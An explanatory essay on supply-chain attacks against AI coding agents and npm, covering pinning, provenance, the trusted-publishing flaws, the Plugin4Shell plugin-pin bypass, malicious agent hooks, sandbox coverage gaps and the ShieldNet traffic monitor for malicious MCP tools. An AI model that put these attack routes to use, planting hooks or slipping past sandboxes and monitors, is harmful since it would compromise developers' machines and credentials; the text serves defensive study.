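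The stored hashes need protection too. Immersive Labs concedes that an attacker with access to the machine could alter them. The tool sidekick, which protects unsaved work in the Neovim editor, can already calculate the hash Codex expects for its hook and record it directly, so that users can skip Codex's review. Malware could do the same, although it would already be running under the user's account. The hashes protect much better against changes that arrive through the repository than against programs on the machine.

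Attackers already use packages to plant agent configuration. Datadog cites three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. Comparing the configuration with stored hashes at startup could have exposed the new hooks, provided that the package had not also updated the hashes and that the developer read the prompt.

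## Pinning, signing and provenance

An agent can compare hashes to detect that a project's configuration has changed, but it can't tell from them who changed it or whether the new version is safe. Registries, marketplaces and build services offer other checks that supply some of this information. Each check supports one narrow claim about a piece of code, and people easily mistake it for a broader one.

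### Four claims about a piece of code

A hash pin is evidence that the content matches what somebody recorded earlier. A signature is evidence that the holder of a particular key approved the content. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build process produced a package, is evidence that the package came from the named build. None of these controls shows that the code is harmless, which is what users mostly want to know.

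The thief who took over the formatting plugin could pass all of these checks. A developer who first installs the plugin the day after the theft pins the malicious release, and all later comparisons succeed. If the thief also copies the author's signing key, the signature is valid. If the thief pushes the altered script to the repository and lets the normal release process run, the attestation is accurate.

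Somebody has to examine code to find out whether it is harmless. Pinning, signing and provenance don't replace that examination, but they are useful because they tie its result to something a computer can check. A reviewer who approves a hash approves the exact bytes behind it, so an attacker who changes any of them produces a version nobody has reviewed.

### How pins and signatures work

npm keeps its pins in a lockfile named package-lock.json. For each package, including indirect dependencies, it records the exact version, the download address and a hash. When a build server later installs from the lockfile, npm computes the hash of every archive it downloads and stops if one differs.

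Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash computed from the files, the commit's description and the hashes of the commits before it. The hash therefore identifies a complete snapshot of a project. A branch name is a much weaker record, because the repository's owner can point it at different code at any time.

A pin also blocks fixes, so someone has to update it periodically. Each update is a new trust decision, and if a bot makes it without review, the pin does little more than delay new releases.

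An author signs a release by computing its hash and transforming the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that content. The npm registry signs every package with its own key, so users can detect changes made to an archive after it left the registry. That signature is not evidence of who uploaded the package.

Authors who manage their own signing keys tend to lose them, forget to replace them or leave them where malware can find them. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids long-lived keys. A person or an automated build job creates a new key pair and proves their identity to Sigstore with a token from a login provider such as GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to that identity. The signer uses the key once and discards it, and Sigstore records the signing in a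 public log that nobody can edit without being detected.

This leaves no key to steal. But an attacker who obtains the identity token can still get a valid certificate, and so can anyone with their own account. A valid signature is therefore of little use unless the user also checks that the identity in the certificate is the one they expected.

### Build provenance and the SLSA levels

A provenance attestation usually lists the package's hash, the source repository, the commit, the branch and the workflow file that ran. To check one, a user verifies the signature, confirms that the hash matches the download and compares the other details with what the project normally does.

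The SLSA specification (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard an attestation is to forge. Level 0 has no requirements. Level 1 requires an attestation, but its producer could have written anything in it. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the attestation, so forging it requires attacking the service. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys out of reach of the code being built.

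These levels measure confidence in the build record, so malicious source code can pass through a Level 3 build unharmed.

### Trusted publishing

For years, automated release jobs logged in to npm with a stored token, and anyone who copied the token could publish from anywhere. Under trusted publishing, the registry instead accepts releases from a build job that the maintainer has named in advance. For a project on GitHub, the maintainer enters the owner, the repository, the workflow filename and an environment, a set of GitHub rules for a job (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025).

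When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. npm then publishes a provenance attestation by default, unless the source repository is private. PyPI, the main registry for Python, uses the same model, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026).

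GitHub said at the launch in July 2025 that nobody could exfiltrate or reuse these short-lived credentials. Within a year, attackers had found several ways to publish through them.

### Malware with valid provenance

In May 2026, malicious versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, appeared on npm with valid attestations. According to the blog Security Horror (2026), the attacker planted altered dependencies in a cache of files that several build jobs shared to save time. When a maintainer later merged a legitimate change, the release job loaded the altered dependencies, which read the job's identity token from memory. The token gave the attacker the authority to publish. The attestations listed the correct repository, branch and workflow, so a user who checked every detail would have found nothing wrong.

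SLSA Level 3 forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, because of attacks like this. In June, GitHub limited less trusted jobs' ability to modify the shared cache.

Attackers used a cruder method against Red Hat on 1 June. After taking over a maintainer's account, they backdoored 32 packages, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (2026). Red Hat protected the main branch of the source repositories, so changes there needed review. The attackers instead created temporary branches, some of which existed for about a second, and put a counterfeit workflow in each. Its filename matched the one in the trusted publishing settings, and npm accepted the releases.

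The attestations truthfully recorded the temporary branches, but npm had no rule about branches to compare them with. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat's settings named no environment, which a maintainer can use to restrict publishing to certain branches. *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, a post on the blog Arrange Act Assert, estimates that making this change takes about five minutes per package. BoostSecurity, which sells supply-chain security, blames the design more than Red Hat, because the safe configuration is optional and most projects never enable it. That seems fair. Users can also protect themselves by checking the branch in the attestation, though few would know which branches a project releases from.

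Neither measure would have helped in September, when an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of the MCP server dforge-mcp. The attacker could already push to the main branch. According to Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026), the attacker changed three lines so that any push would start the release workflow, then rewrote the workflow 14 minutes later to publish unattended. The attestation lists the attacker's commit on the project's real main branch.

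CloudSEK, a security company that investigated the attack, described each step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key" and found that the attacker had not exploited a flaw in any of the software involved. The malicious code ran when a user started the server, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. CloudSEK also advises treating any lockfile that pins the bad version as a sign of compromise. Installing from that lockfile would reinstall the malware.

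Provenance is still useful despite these cases. An attacker could once use a stolen npm token from any computer, but now has to act inside the project's repository, where the attempt leaves a public record. Investigators used such records to trace the Red Hat releases to branches that no longer existed.

The package manager pnpm has a setting that blocks a version whose publishing evidence is weaker than that of earlier versions (pnpm, 2025). If a project has always released through trusted publishing and a new version is published with an ordinary token, a thief may have published it from their own machine. The setting also blocks releases from honest maintainers who change their build service, so it allows exceptions. It would not have stopped the TanStack, Red Hat or dforge-mcp releases, which all had the strongest grade of evidence.

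Another approach is to require human approval before publication. npm's staged publishing, an optional feature since May 2026, holds each release until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can now approve a staged release only after malware scanning finishes. BoostSecurity believes staging would have stopped the Red Hat releases, because the attackers published automatically. Staging offers less protection if the attacker controls the maintainer's computer and can wait for the maintainer to approve a release.

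Attackers pursue that kind of access. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about Node.js, describes strangers who urged its author to install "review software" from a direct download link. The same campaign targeted many maintainers of widely used packages.

### The npm trusted publishing flaw

Trusted publishing also depends on how the registry identifies a repository. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified some repositories only by name, and that a stranger could claim a name after its owner stopped using it. They reported the flaw to GitHub on 6 June 2026 and published it in October.

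GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same when the repository is renamed or transferred, and includes that number in its identity tokens. npm did not check this number until a package had been published successfully from the repository. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Golan Myers of Bloom, who compared this to a lock that "checks the address on the door" but not who owns the house.

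For example, a maintainer might set up trusted publishing, keep releasing with a token out of habit, and later rename the repository. The old name becomes available, but npm's settings still refer to it. A stranger who registers that name and adds a workflow file with the expected filename can then publish new versions of the package. Bloom tested the whole attack on its own packages and repositories.

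The attacker steals nothing, and the release comes with a valid attestation for the attacker's repository, as Zorz reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). Because the attacker has taken over the old name, a user who compares names would see a match. Only the permanent number would show that the repository had changed. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes trusted publishing as a policy under which npm rejects any request that doesn't come from the approved source, but for these packages npm enforced the policy and still let in the wrong party.

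Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred each, so most were obscure, but an attacker may need only one package inside a company's build system. GitHub already retires some popular repository names when an account disappears. Myers told Zorz that the count included only names a stranger could actually claim. Myers does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

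GitHub validated the report within three days but took almost four months to release a fix, as Adebayo notes in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026). Since 2 October, new trusted publishing settings expire after 48 hours unless the project publishes through them. The first successful release ties the settings to the repository's permanent identity, and switching to another repository requires new settings with a new 48-hour deadline. npm also refuses tokens from workflow runs triggered by issue comments.

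The fix still leaves npm relying on a name for up to two days, but few maintainers would abandon a repository that soon after setting it up. GitHub has not said whether it linked permanent identities to settings that maintainers had already used to publish before the change.

Tal Skverer disclosed the general problem of recycled names in February 2025, according to BoostSecurity. GitHub's first attempt to add permanent numbers to the identity in its tokens was also flawed, because it joined an organisation's name and number with a hyphen, which names can also contain. An organisation called "acme-123" would therefore have looked the same as organisation number 123, called "acme". GitHub disabled the feature about an hour after a researcher reported this, and later restored it with "@" as the separator.

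### Waiting before installing

A package manager can block many malicious releases without checking any signature by refusing versions newer than a minimum age set by the user and choosing an older version if necessary. This works because attackers usually want their malware to spread before anyone notices it, and researchers and scanners often find it within hours.

The malicious dforge-mcp release was the latest version for less than 36 minutes. The surviving Red Hat releases appeared over about three and a half hours, and npm had removed them by that evening. A developer who waited three days before installing any new release would have avoided both.

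npm added a setting for this in February 2026, as Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) reports. In July, GitHub went further with Dependabot, its service for proposing dependency updates, which now waits three days by default. Security updates still go out immediately, according to GitHub, because a delay would leave users exposed to a flaw that attackers may already know about.

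Even if everybody waits, malware can still be discovered, because scanners can examine a release without any user installing it and the maintainer may notice an unexpected version. An attacker who publishes code that does nothing for a week is a bigger problem. The formatting plugin's thief might also escape notice for three days, since the script still formats code correctly and has only 1,000 users. Waiting works best for popular packages that many people inspect.

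### Which control stops which route

The table applies these controls to the five ways a trusted source can turn hostile. It assumes that users check an attestation's details, not just its presence, and refuse releases without one.

| Route | Pin to a reviewed version | Author's signature | Trusted publishing with provenance | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is malicious from the start | Helps only if the review finds the malicious code | No: the author signs the malware | No: the author's own build made it | Only if someone detects it in time |
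| A thief takes over the author's account | Yes, until someone moves the pin | Yes, if the thief lacks the signing key | Stops a thief with only an npm token, but not one who can push to the release branch | Often, if the attack is noticeable |
| An attacker subverts the build | Yes, if the pin covers the finished package | No, if the build job does the signing | Exposes an unexpected branch or workflow, but not a poisoned cache | Often, if the attack is noticeable |
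| The repository changes hands | Yes, until someone moves the pin | Yes, if the old owner keeps the key | No: a transferred repository keeps its permanent number | Little help, because the new owner can be patient |
| An attacker poisons a dependency | Yes, if the lockfile includes the dependency | Only if someone checks the dependency's signature | Only if someone checks the dependency's attestation, with the same limits | Often, if the wait covers indirect dependencies |

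A reviewed pin helps against more routes than anything else in the table because it blocks good and bad changes alike, so the user doesn't have to tell them apart. This works only if the host program installs the pinned version, which four major coding agents failed to ensure.

### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of AIR Security published Plugin4Shell, a way to make an agent install unreviewed code while the pin appeared intact. It affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

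A marketplace's catalog can pin a plugin to a commit hash. The marketplace's operator, or a company's security team, reviews the plugin at that commit and expects every agent to install only that code, whatever later happens to the repository. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* cites the company's earlier research, which found 925 skills, already in use on about 134,000 agents, that attackers could take over by claiming the repositories behind them. The industry adopted pinning to prevent such takeovers.

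The agents downloaded the plugin's repository and ran a Git command to check out the pinned commit, which means placing that version's files in the working folder. When Git reported success, they installed the files without confirming which commit it had checked out.

Git lets people refer to a commit by its hash or by the name of a branch, and a branch can have almost any name. Someone who controls the repository can name a branch after the pinned hash and put different code in it. As Constantin explains in *Plugin4Shell* (2026), Git uses the branch when a name could refer to either a branch or a commit. The agent then installs the attacker's code but reports the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit but then referred to it by a temporary label that could also be a branch's name, with the same result.

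The mistake is easy to make because the request contained the right hash and Git completed it without reporting an error. The agents' developers passed the hash to Git but didn't check the result against it. The fix is one line of code that runs after the checkout, compares the hash of the commit now in the folder with the pin, and stops the installation if they differ.

To carry out this attack, someone has to control the plugin's repository, but they don't need access to the marketplace or the victim's machine. The attacker could be a dishonest author, someone who has stolen the maintainer's account, or a new owner. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) notes that the attack needs no click when the agent updates plugins automatically.

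AIR Security writes of "millions of agents affected", but its own article says that GitHub does not accept branch names that look like commit hashes, so the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot needed a plugin hosted on another service. A marketplace could have blocked it by listing only plugins on GitHub, although the agents officially support other hosts and the restriction would not have protected Gemini CLI. AIR doesn't say how many pinned plugins were on services that allowed the attack. It also sells a marketplace and a filter for agent plugins, and states in the same article that customers of both were safe.

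The technical finding is sound, and two vendors changed their programs because of it. But the company's claim to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept, given earlier cases such as the mcp-remote flaw.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September.

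| Agent | Outcome | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June | None of the nine release notes mentions the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August | The changelog has an entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix it | Google had moved consumer users to another program in June |

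When AIR published, the flaw had no CVE number, and none of the vendors had issued an advisory. Digital Matters still found neither when it published on 6 October. Claude Code users who relied on release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry in June. People who stayed on Gemini CLI will not get a fix.

### A promise about the trusted source

The exclusion argument appears to rule out Plugin4Shell, because the attacker is the source whose code the user chose to run. AIR Security itself notes that a malicious plugin "does not need to escalate anything".

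But the argument applies only to code that is already running. A working pin keeps the machine on a version that somebody reviewed earlier, so an attacker who controls the repository also needs a flaw in the host program to take control of the machine.

If every source stayed honest and kept its accounts secure, a pin would still prevent accidental breakage but would do almost nothing for security. So a maker can't reasonably say it owes users nothing when a hostile plugin author defeats a pin, on the grounds that such authors are outside its threat model. That would exclude nearly every attack the pin exists to stop.

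The exclusion argument therefore needs an exception. A maker may decline to defend users against a trusted source in general, but if it offers a control that limits what that source can do, it is responsible if that control fails. PyTorch's maintainers were in a similar position once they described loading a model with weights_only as secure. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line program explicitly describes a pinned plugin as immune to branch moves, a guarantee that Plugin4Shell broke.

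The exception covers only the substitution of one version for another. If the reviewer approved a malicious commit, or the pinned plugin downloads more code when it runs, the pin has still worked as its maker promised, so the exclusion argument applies again.

Plugin4Shell and Mindgard's reports about changed project files deserve different answers, even though both begin with an attacker who can write to a repository the user trusts. Anthropic told Mindgard that trust in a folder covers its contents as they change, so users had no guarantee that the files would stay the same. But when a marketplace pins a plugin, it names one commit, and an agent that accepts the pin has no authority to install another.

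## Permissions and sandboxes for code that is already trusted

Pinning a version can keep a release published by a thief off a machine, but it can't limit what an approved version does once it runs. The formatting plugin needs only one project's source files, but its script can also read the credentials in the user's home folder.

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access it needs for its task. GitHub applied this principle to npm's access tokens in 2026. Some tokens let a program skip two-factor authentication, and anyone who stole one could create more tokens or add a maintainer to a package. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that these actions now require a person to complete the two-factor check. From January 2027, GitHub also plans to stop such tokens from publishing packages directly.

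A sandbox applies the same principle to running code, by enforcing a limit on the files, network and processes it can reach.

Restricting trusted code makes sense because trust is an assumption, and a stolen password or a poisoned dependency can make it false without the user noticing. A sandbox limits the damage when this happens, and also when an honest author makes a mistake. The script that ran part of a file name as a command, for example, would have exposed far less if it could reach only the project folder.

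### Where to set the limit

A host program's designers can stop outside code from running automatically, as npm now does with install scripts. They can limit what a whole process can reach, which applies the same limits to all the code in it. Or they can isolate plugins from one another and give each its own permissions, as browsers do with extensions.

Blocking automatic starts would break the formatting plugin, because its hook is supposed to run after every edit. A limit around the whole agent would have to allow everything the agent and its other plugins need, so the formatting plugin would have that access too. Of these designs, only a separate limit for the plugin could restrict it to the files it formats.

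### Install scripts from Shai-Hulud to npm 12

Install scripts are useful to attackers because they run automatically on every machine that installs the package, usually before anyone has read the code. In September 2025, attackers used them to spread Shai-Hulud, which NodeSource calls the first npm malware that could truly replicate itself. Its post-install script searched each machine for npm, GitHub and cloud credentials and sent them to GitHub repositories that the attackers controlled. It also added itself to other packages, eventually more than 500. A second wave in November ran its code before installation, through preinstall scripts.

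According to GitHub, attackers chose install scripts because they could collect credentials without waiting for a program to load the package. This speed is especially useful for a worm, since each stolen publishing credential may let it infect more packages.

The package manager pnpm stopped running dependencies' post-install scripts automatically in version 10. GitHub later announced, on 9 June 2026, that npm would block install scripts by default. By then, attackers had found a way to run code without declaring an install script. Miasma, malware that researchers first saw on 4 June, used a file named binding.gyp, which tells npm how to compile a package's native code. If a package has this file and no install script, older versions of npm start the build automatically, and in the affected packages the build ran Miasma. NodeSource counts around 57 such packages.

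GitHub released npm 12 in July and tagged it "latest". It blocks these automatic builds as well as declared install scripts. It also refuses dependencies from web addresses outside the registry unless someone allows them. Developers can list the blocked scripts and approve or deny each package. GitHub recommends doing this in a late release of npm 11, which only warns about the scripts.

The new default leaves packages such as bcrypt and better-sqlite3 incomplete until someone approves their install scripts, which download or compile a component. A developer who approves the whole list to repair a broken build loses most of the protection. Some packages no longer need approval. The image library sharp, for instance, supplies its compiled components as ordinary packages.

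### Code that runs on import

On 14 July, about a week after npm 12 came out, attackers published five malicious versions of four packages from AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing software interfaces and generating code. None had an install script. Microsoft (2026) found that the malicious code ran as soon as a program imported one of the packages. The code started a hidden process, which downloaded a second program that gave the attackers remote control of the machine. This second program also had modules for stealing credentials and spreading to other packages, but the attackers had switched them off.

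Microsoft's explanation for this is that packages without install scripts could pass security tools that look mainly for those scripts, though the timing also makes it look like a response to npm 12. Checkmarx, a security vendor, argues that npm's change may push more attackers towards code that runs on import. The dforge-mcp release in September fits that prediction, since its malicious code ran when a user started the server, but two cases are too few to show how common the shift is.

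NodeSource says that npm 12 "removes a trigger, not a capability". Attackers who abandon install scripts can no longer run code on a machine that downloads a package but never loads it, and they may have to wait before their code runs elsewhere. The wait may be short for a package that people use.

Honest package authors may weaken the new default too. OpenSourceMalware, a site that covers malicious packages, expects some of them to replace install scripts with a setup command that users run themselves, and attackers to copy the practice. The site has also described malware that uses automatic features of code editors to start running.

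### The Node.js permission model

If a package's code is going to run anyway, the remaining option is to limit what it can do. Node.js has a permission model for this, which developers turn on with the `--permission` flag. Node.js then denies the program access to most files, the network, other programs, native add-ons and several other features unless the developer grants it. The network limits were added later than the rest, in version 25.

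Suppose the formatting plugin's hook ran its script in Node.js with these limits and access only to the project folder. The thief's version would still format code, but Node.js would block it with an error when it tried to open a credentials file in the home folder or contact the thief's server. The AsyncAPI malware would have failed at an early step unless the developer had allowed the program to start other processes.

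A program can also give up access it no longer needs. It might read the files in its configuration folder at startup and then permanently drop permission to read that folder, so code running later can't open the files again. Files that are already open stay open.

The permission model's main weakness is that it applies to the whole process. If an online shop's program needs its customer database and a network connection, every package it loads gets both. The model also leaves environment variables readable, according to NodeSource, and developers often store passwords in them. According to the Node.js project, a restricted process can follow symbolic links (files that point to other locations) outside the permitted folders. It can also make another Node.js program running under the same account open its debugger.

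The maintainers' written promises are as limited as their "seat belt" comparison suggests. NodeSource quotes the project's security policy as saying that the model is meant to reduce the effects of mistakes in trusted code, "not to act as a security boundary" against deliberate misuse. A strategy document from the version 20 source code says the project wants to support experiments with permissions but does not plan to provide a supported sandbox.

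Yet the Node.js security guide also says the permission model can "help contain the impact of malicious or compromised dependencies". Both statements can be true, because a limit may stop ordinary malware but fail against an attacker who has prepared for it. But a developer who reads only the guide could easily expect more protection than the maintainers promise.

### CVEs for bypassing the permission model

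The maintainers treat many bypasses of the permission model as vulnerabilities. Node.js's *Wednesday, July 29, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) lists 11 flaws, three of which let a program get around its file limits. The most serious of the three, rated high, could let a program with access to one path reach others outside the permitted list. The descriptions of the other two mention a possible "bypass of the intended security boundary". That contradicts the policy NodeSource quotes.

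Part of the conflict disappears if the attacker supplies data rather than code. *CVE-2026-21636 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that let a hostile web address make a program connect to a service on the same machine, although the developer had not granted network access. This could happen even if no package in the program was malicious. The maintainers can treat the flaw as a vulnerability without promising to contain malicious code, because a safeguard for trusted code should still work when that code handles hostile input.

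Other bypasses are harder to explain this way. GCVE's *CVE-2025-55130* (2026) describes a script that uses a chain of symbolic links to escape the folder it is allowed to read. The entry rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10 and says it breaks "expected isolation guarantees". Non-malicious code would rarely build such a chain, so the description suggests that users expect the permission model to restrain a hostile script.

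The maintainers' practice makes sense if they promise to fix known gaps without promising that no others exist, as PyTorch's maintainers do with weights_only. But they should not call the permission model a boundary in one place and deny that it is one in another. Until they settle on one description, developers should rely on the more cautious one.

For the high-severity flaw, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-58043* recommends leaving the permission model off, but notes that this may remove an intended layer of security. That would be a poor choice for a developer who uses the model to limit dependencies. The flaw may let a program reach some files outside its permitted list, but turning the model off removes the restriction entirely and lets the program reach every file the user's account can.

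### Containers, virtual machines and network limits

Node.js code runs in the same process as the checks that are supposed to restrict it, so a stronger limit has to be enforced from outside that process.

A container gives programs their own view of the files and network but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel must still break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. NodeSource recommends containers for installing and building packages, and stronger isolation, such as lightweight virtual machines, for untrusted code.

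If an agent runs inside a container or virtual machine, the hooks and local MCP servers it starts normally run there too. A container can protect the rest of the laptop from a plugin running inside it, but it doesn't protect anything the developer puts in the same container, such as cloud credentials.

Limits on outgoing traffic take effect later in an attack. Malicious code may read a secret but can't send it to an address the administrator hasn't approved. These limits cover local MCP servers if their traffic passes through the same filter. Remote servers need separate attention. OpenAI explains in its advice on limiting an agent's network access that connections to remote MCP servers come from OpenAI's service, not the customer's environment, so a filter in that environment would not intercept them.

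The list of approved addresses can also be too broad. Shai-Hulud sent stolen credentials to repositories on GitHub, which many build servers need to contact. A rule that allowed all traffic to GitHub would have let the credentials through. GitHub is testing a firewall for its build service, but the preview records outgoing traffic and does not yet block it. Harden-Runner, from the security company StepSecurity, can already block connections to unapproved domains.

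### What the coding agents' sandboxes cover

Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits which files and network addresses Claude's shell commands can access. Anthropic states that the sandbox does not cover Claude's file tools, MCP servers or hooks. On Windows, it works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

The formatting plugin's script runs from a hook, so it would run outside this sandbox. A developer could turn the sandbox on, see Claude's own commands fail to open the credentials file, and still lose the credentials to the thief.

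This design fits a threat model in which the plugins are trusted but the language model might make a bad decision or follow instructions from a hostile file. OpenClaw's maintainers make a similar distinction. The design gives little protection against source compromise, because the compromised code runs outside the limit.

Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox runtime. In its comparison of sandboxing methods, Anthropic says the runtime can enclose the whole Claude Code process, including MCP servers and hooks, without a container. The runtime takes more effort to set up than the built-in sandbox does on a Mac. Anthropic says the runtime can also confine an individual MCP server, so a user could restrict a database server to its database and a documentation server to one website.

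By default, OpenAI's Codex can edit files in the project folder but asks before editing files elsewhere. Its commands have no network access unless the user allows it, according to OpenAI. These limits apply to the agent's own edits and commands, but the hooks and local MCP servers that a project defines run with the user's privileges.

Codex also asks for approval when an MCP tool is about to do something destructive, but it relies on the tool's own label to identify these actions. The label can help an honest author prevent accidents, but an attacker who controls the server can leave it out.

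| Limit | What it restricts | Does it cover hooks and local MCP servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Node.js permission model | One Node.js process | Only those written for Node.js and started with the flag |
| Container or virtual machine | Everything inside it | Yes, if the agent starts them there |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Network destinations | Yes, if their traffic passes through the filter |
| Browser extension permissions | Each browser extension | No, because agent plugins run outside the browser |
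| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Shell commands that Claude runs | No |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime around Claude Code | The whole Claude Code process | Yes |
| Codex's default sandbox | The agent's own edits and commands | No |

Agent tools should be easier to isolate than npm packages. Packages in one Node.js program share a process, but a local MCP server and a command that a hook starts each have their own. The operating system can therefore give each one different limits without any change to the protocol.

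### Detecting malicious tools from their traffic

Some researchers try to detect misuse of access that a tool already has. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies MCP tools that contain hidden malicious code but otherwise behave exactly like the originals. In one example, a tool reports the correct time while also copying the configuration of devices on the network. The tool's description and answers are harmless, so a scanner that reads only those would not detect the copying.

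ShieldNet monitors a tool's network traffic. A proxy on the user's machine decrypts web traffic, and another program turns it into a list of events, such as a request for a particular address. A small language model then classifies the list as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. The researchers trained the model on examples of both.

The ShieldNet evaluation added 29 kinds of attack to tools from 139 real MCP servers and used different servers for training and testing. ShieldNet wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless tools. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.998 out of 1. Scanners that read tool descriptions, and language models that read tools' inputs and outputs, scored about 0.05 or less. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did better when they read the network traffic, but they flagged more than a quarter of the harmless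 tools.

About 95% of the test cases were malicious, so the F1 score is a poor guide to everyday use. If one tool in 1,000 were malicious, an error rate of 2.2% would produce about 22 false alarms for each real attack. ShieldNet also scored 0.987 on balanced accuracy, which gives harmless and malicious tools equal weight. For individual tool calls, the false alarm rate was 0.8%, so an agent that made 250 harmless calls a day would produce about two false alarms a day.

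ShieldNet can also examine traffic while a tool runs. In its most accurate setting, it detected attacks an average of 5.8 seconds after they had finished, which is too late to prevent a password from being stolen. A faster setting cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but wrongly flagged 16.5% of harmless traces, compared with 2.9% in the slower one. The current version detects attacks but does not block them.

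It cannot detect damage that stays on the machine, such as deleted files, or actions that a remote MCP server takes elsewhere. The test attacks also ran every time the agent called the tool. Yuan and colleagues leave for future work attacks that wait or run only under certain conditions, which a patient attacker would probably use.

The monitor becomes another trusted part of the system, because its proxy can read the agent's decrypted traffic. Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tamper with the monitor, which is hard to guarantee if a malicious MCP server runs under the same account without a sandbox. ShieldNet would work best alongside a sandbox that keeps tools away from the monitor and blocks most of the access they don't need.

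### Tools that need broad access

A common objection to sandboxes is that useful tools need broad access. A deployment tool, for example, can't work without cloud credentials and a connection to the cloud provider. Yuan and colleagues add that permission systems need a correct policy for every server in advance and miss attacks that use only permitted actions.

This objection is strongest against a single limit around a whole agent. An agent that formats code, queries a database and deploys releases needs access for all three jobs, so under a shared limit the formatter also gets the cloud credentials. Separate limits for each plugin avoid this. The deployment tool remains dangerous, but an attacker who takes over the formatter can reach only the project's source files.

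To steal a credential, code must read it and then send it somewhere, but a tool may need broad access to only files or only the network. A program that searches every file on a laptop may work without a network connection, while a weather service needs the network but has no reason to read the home folder.

The deployment tool needs both, so its user has to limit what the credential can do instead. A stolen credential that can only update one application does less harm than one that can delete a company's databases. GitHub's new limits on npm tokens follow the same reasoning.

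Someone still has to write these policies and update them when a tool gains a feature. If a sandbox blocks too much legitimate work, users will switch it off or allow everything. In Node.js, a single asterisk is enough to allow access to all files. Plugin authors could make the policies easier to write by declaring what their tools need, as browser extension authors do. The host program should ask the user again if a new release requests more. For the formatting plugin, a new request for network access would have been a useful warning.

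### What a maker takes on by offering a sandbox

A maker who offers a sandbox takes on more responsibility, as does one who accepts pins. Node.js maintainers issue CVEs for bypasses of the permission model even though they say it is not a security boundary, so a maker may still have to fix such flaws despite a disclaimer.

But the maker's added responsibility covers only the limit it describes. Claude Code's built-in sandbox has failed if a shell command escapes it, but not if an MCP server reads a private key, because the sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers. A clear description also tells users what they still need to protect, if they see it before they turn the sandbox on.

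A maker could avoid the extra reports by offering no sandbox. It might then publish fewer CVEs than a competitor that confines its plugins, but its users would lose more whenever a trusted author's account was stolen.

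## What registries and marketplaces check and promise

A sandbox limits hostile code after it arrives. The distributor (the registry or marketplace that lists or delivers the code) has a chance to stop it earlier. Users often overestimate how much distributors check, because a distributor can offer four services and only one involves examining the code.

A distributor that hosts code stores each release and delivers the same bytes to everyone who asks for it. To confirm identity, a distributor checks that a publisher controls a particular account, build job or registered business. In content review, a person or program looks for harmful behaviour in the code. Removal means taking down a bad item after someone finds it.

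Hosting and identity checks would not have stopped the thief who took over the formatting plugin, and removal would have protected only developers who had not yet received the release.

### Listings that look like endorsements

In late 2025, the security company Koi showed how readily people install the extensions their editor recommends. The editors Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae are based on Visual Studio Code and inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that some of these extensions did not exist on Open VSX, the registry these editors use, so anyone could have published malware there under their names.

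Koi instead published extensions that did nothing and openly labeled them as placeholders, according to Botcrawl's *VSCode Forks Expose Developers to Recommended Extension Supply Chain Attacks*. More than 500 people installed the PostgreSQL placeholder, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. Open VSX had only hosted the extension, and the editors had recommended a name without checking who owned it. Cursor fixed the problem within days. Google first marked the report as infeasible and later removed some of the recommendations.

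A Cursor user described a real attack of this kind in *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum. Someone had claimed the name of one of the user's Visual Studio Code extensions and published malware under it on Open VSX. Cursor installed the malware when it transferred the user's extensions, and the user asked how it had passed Cursor's scanning.

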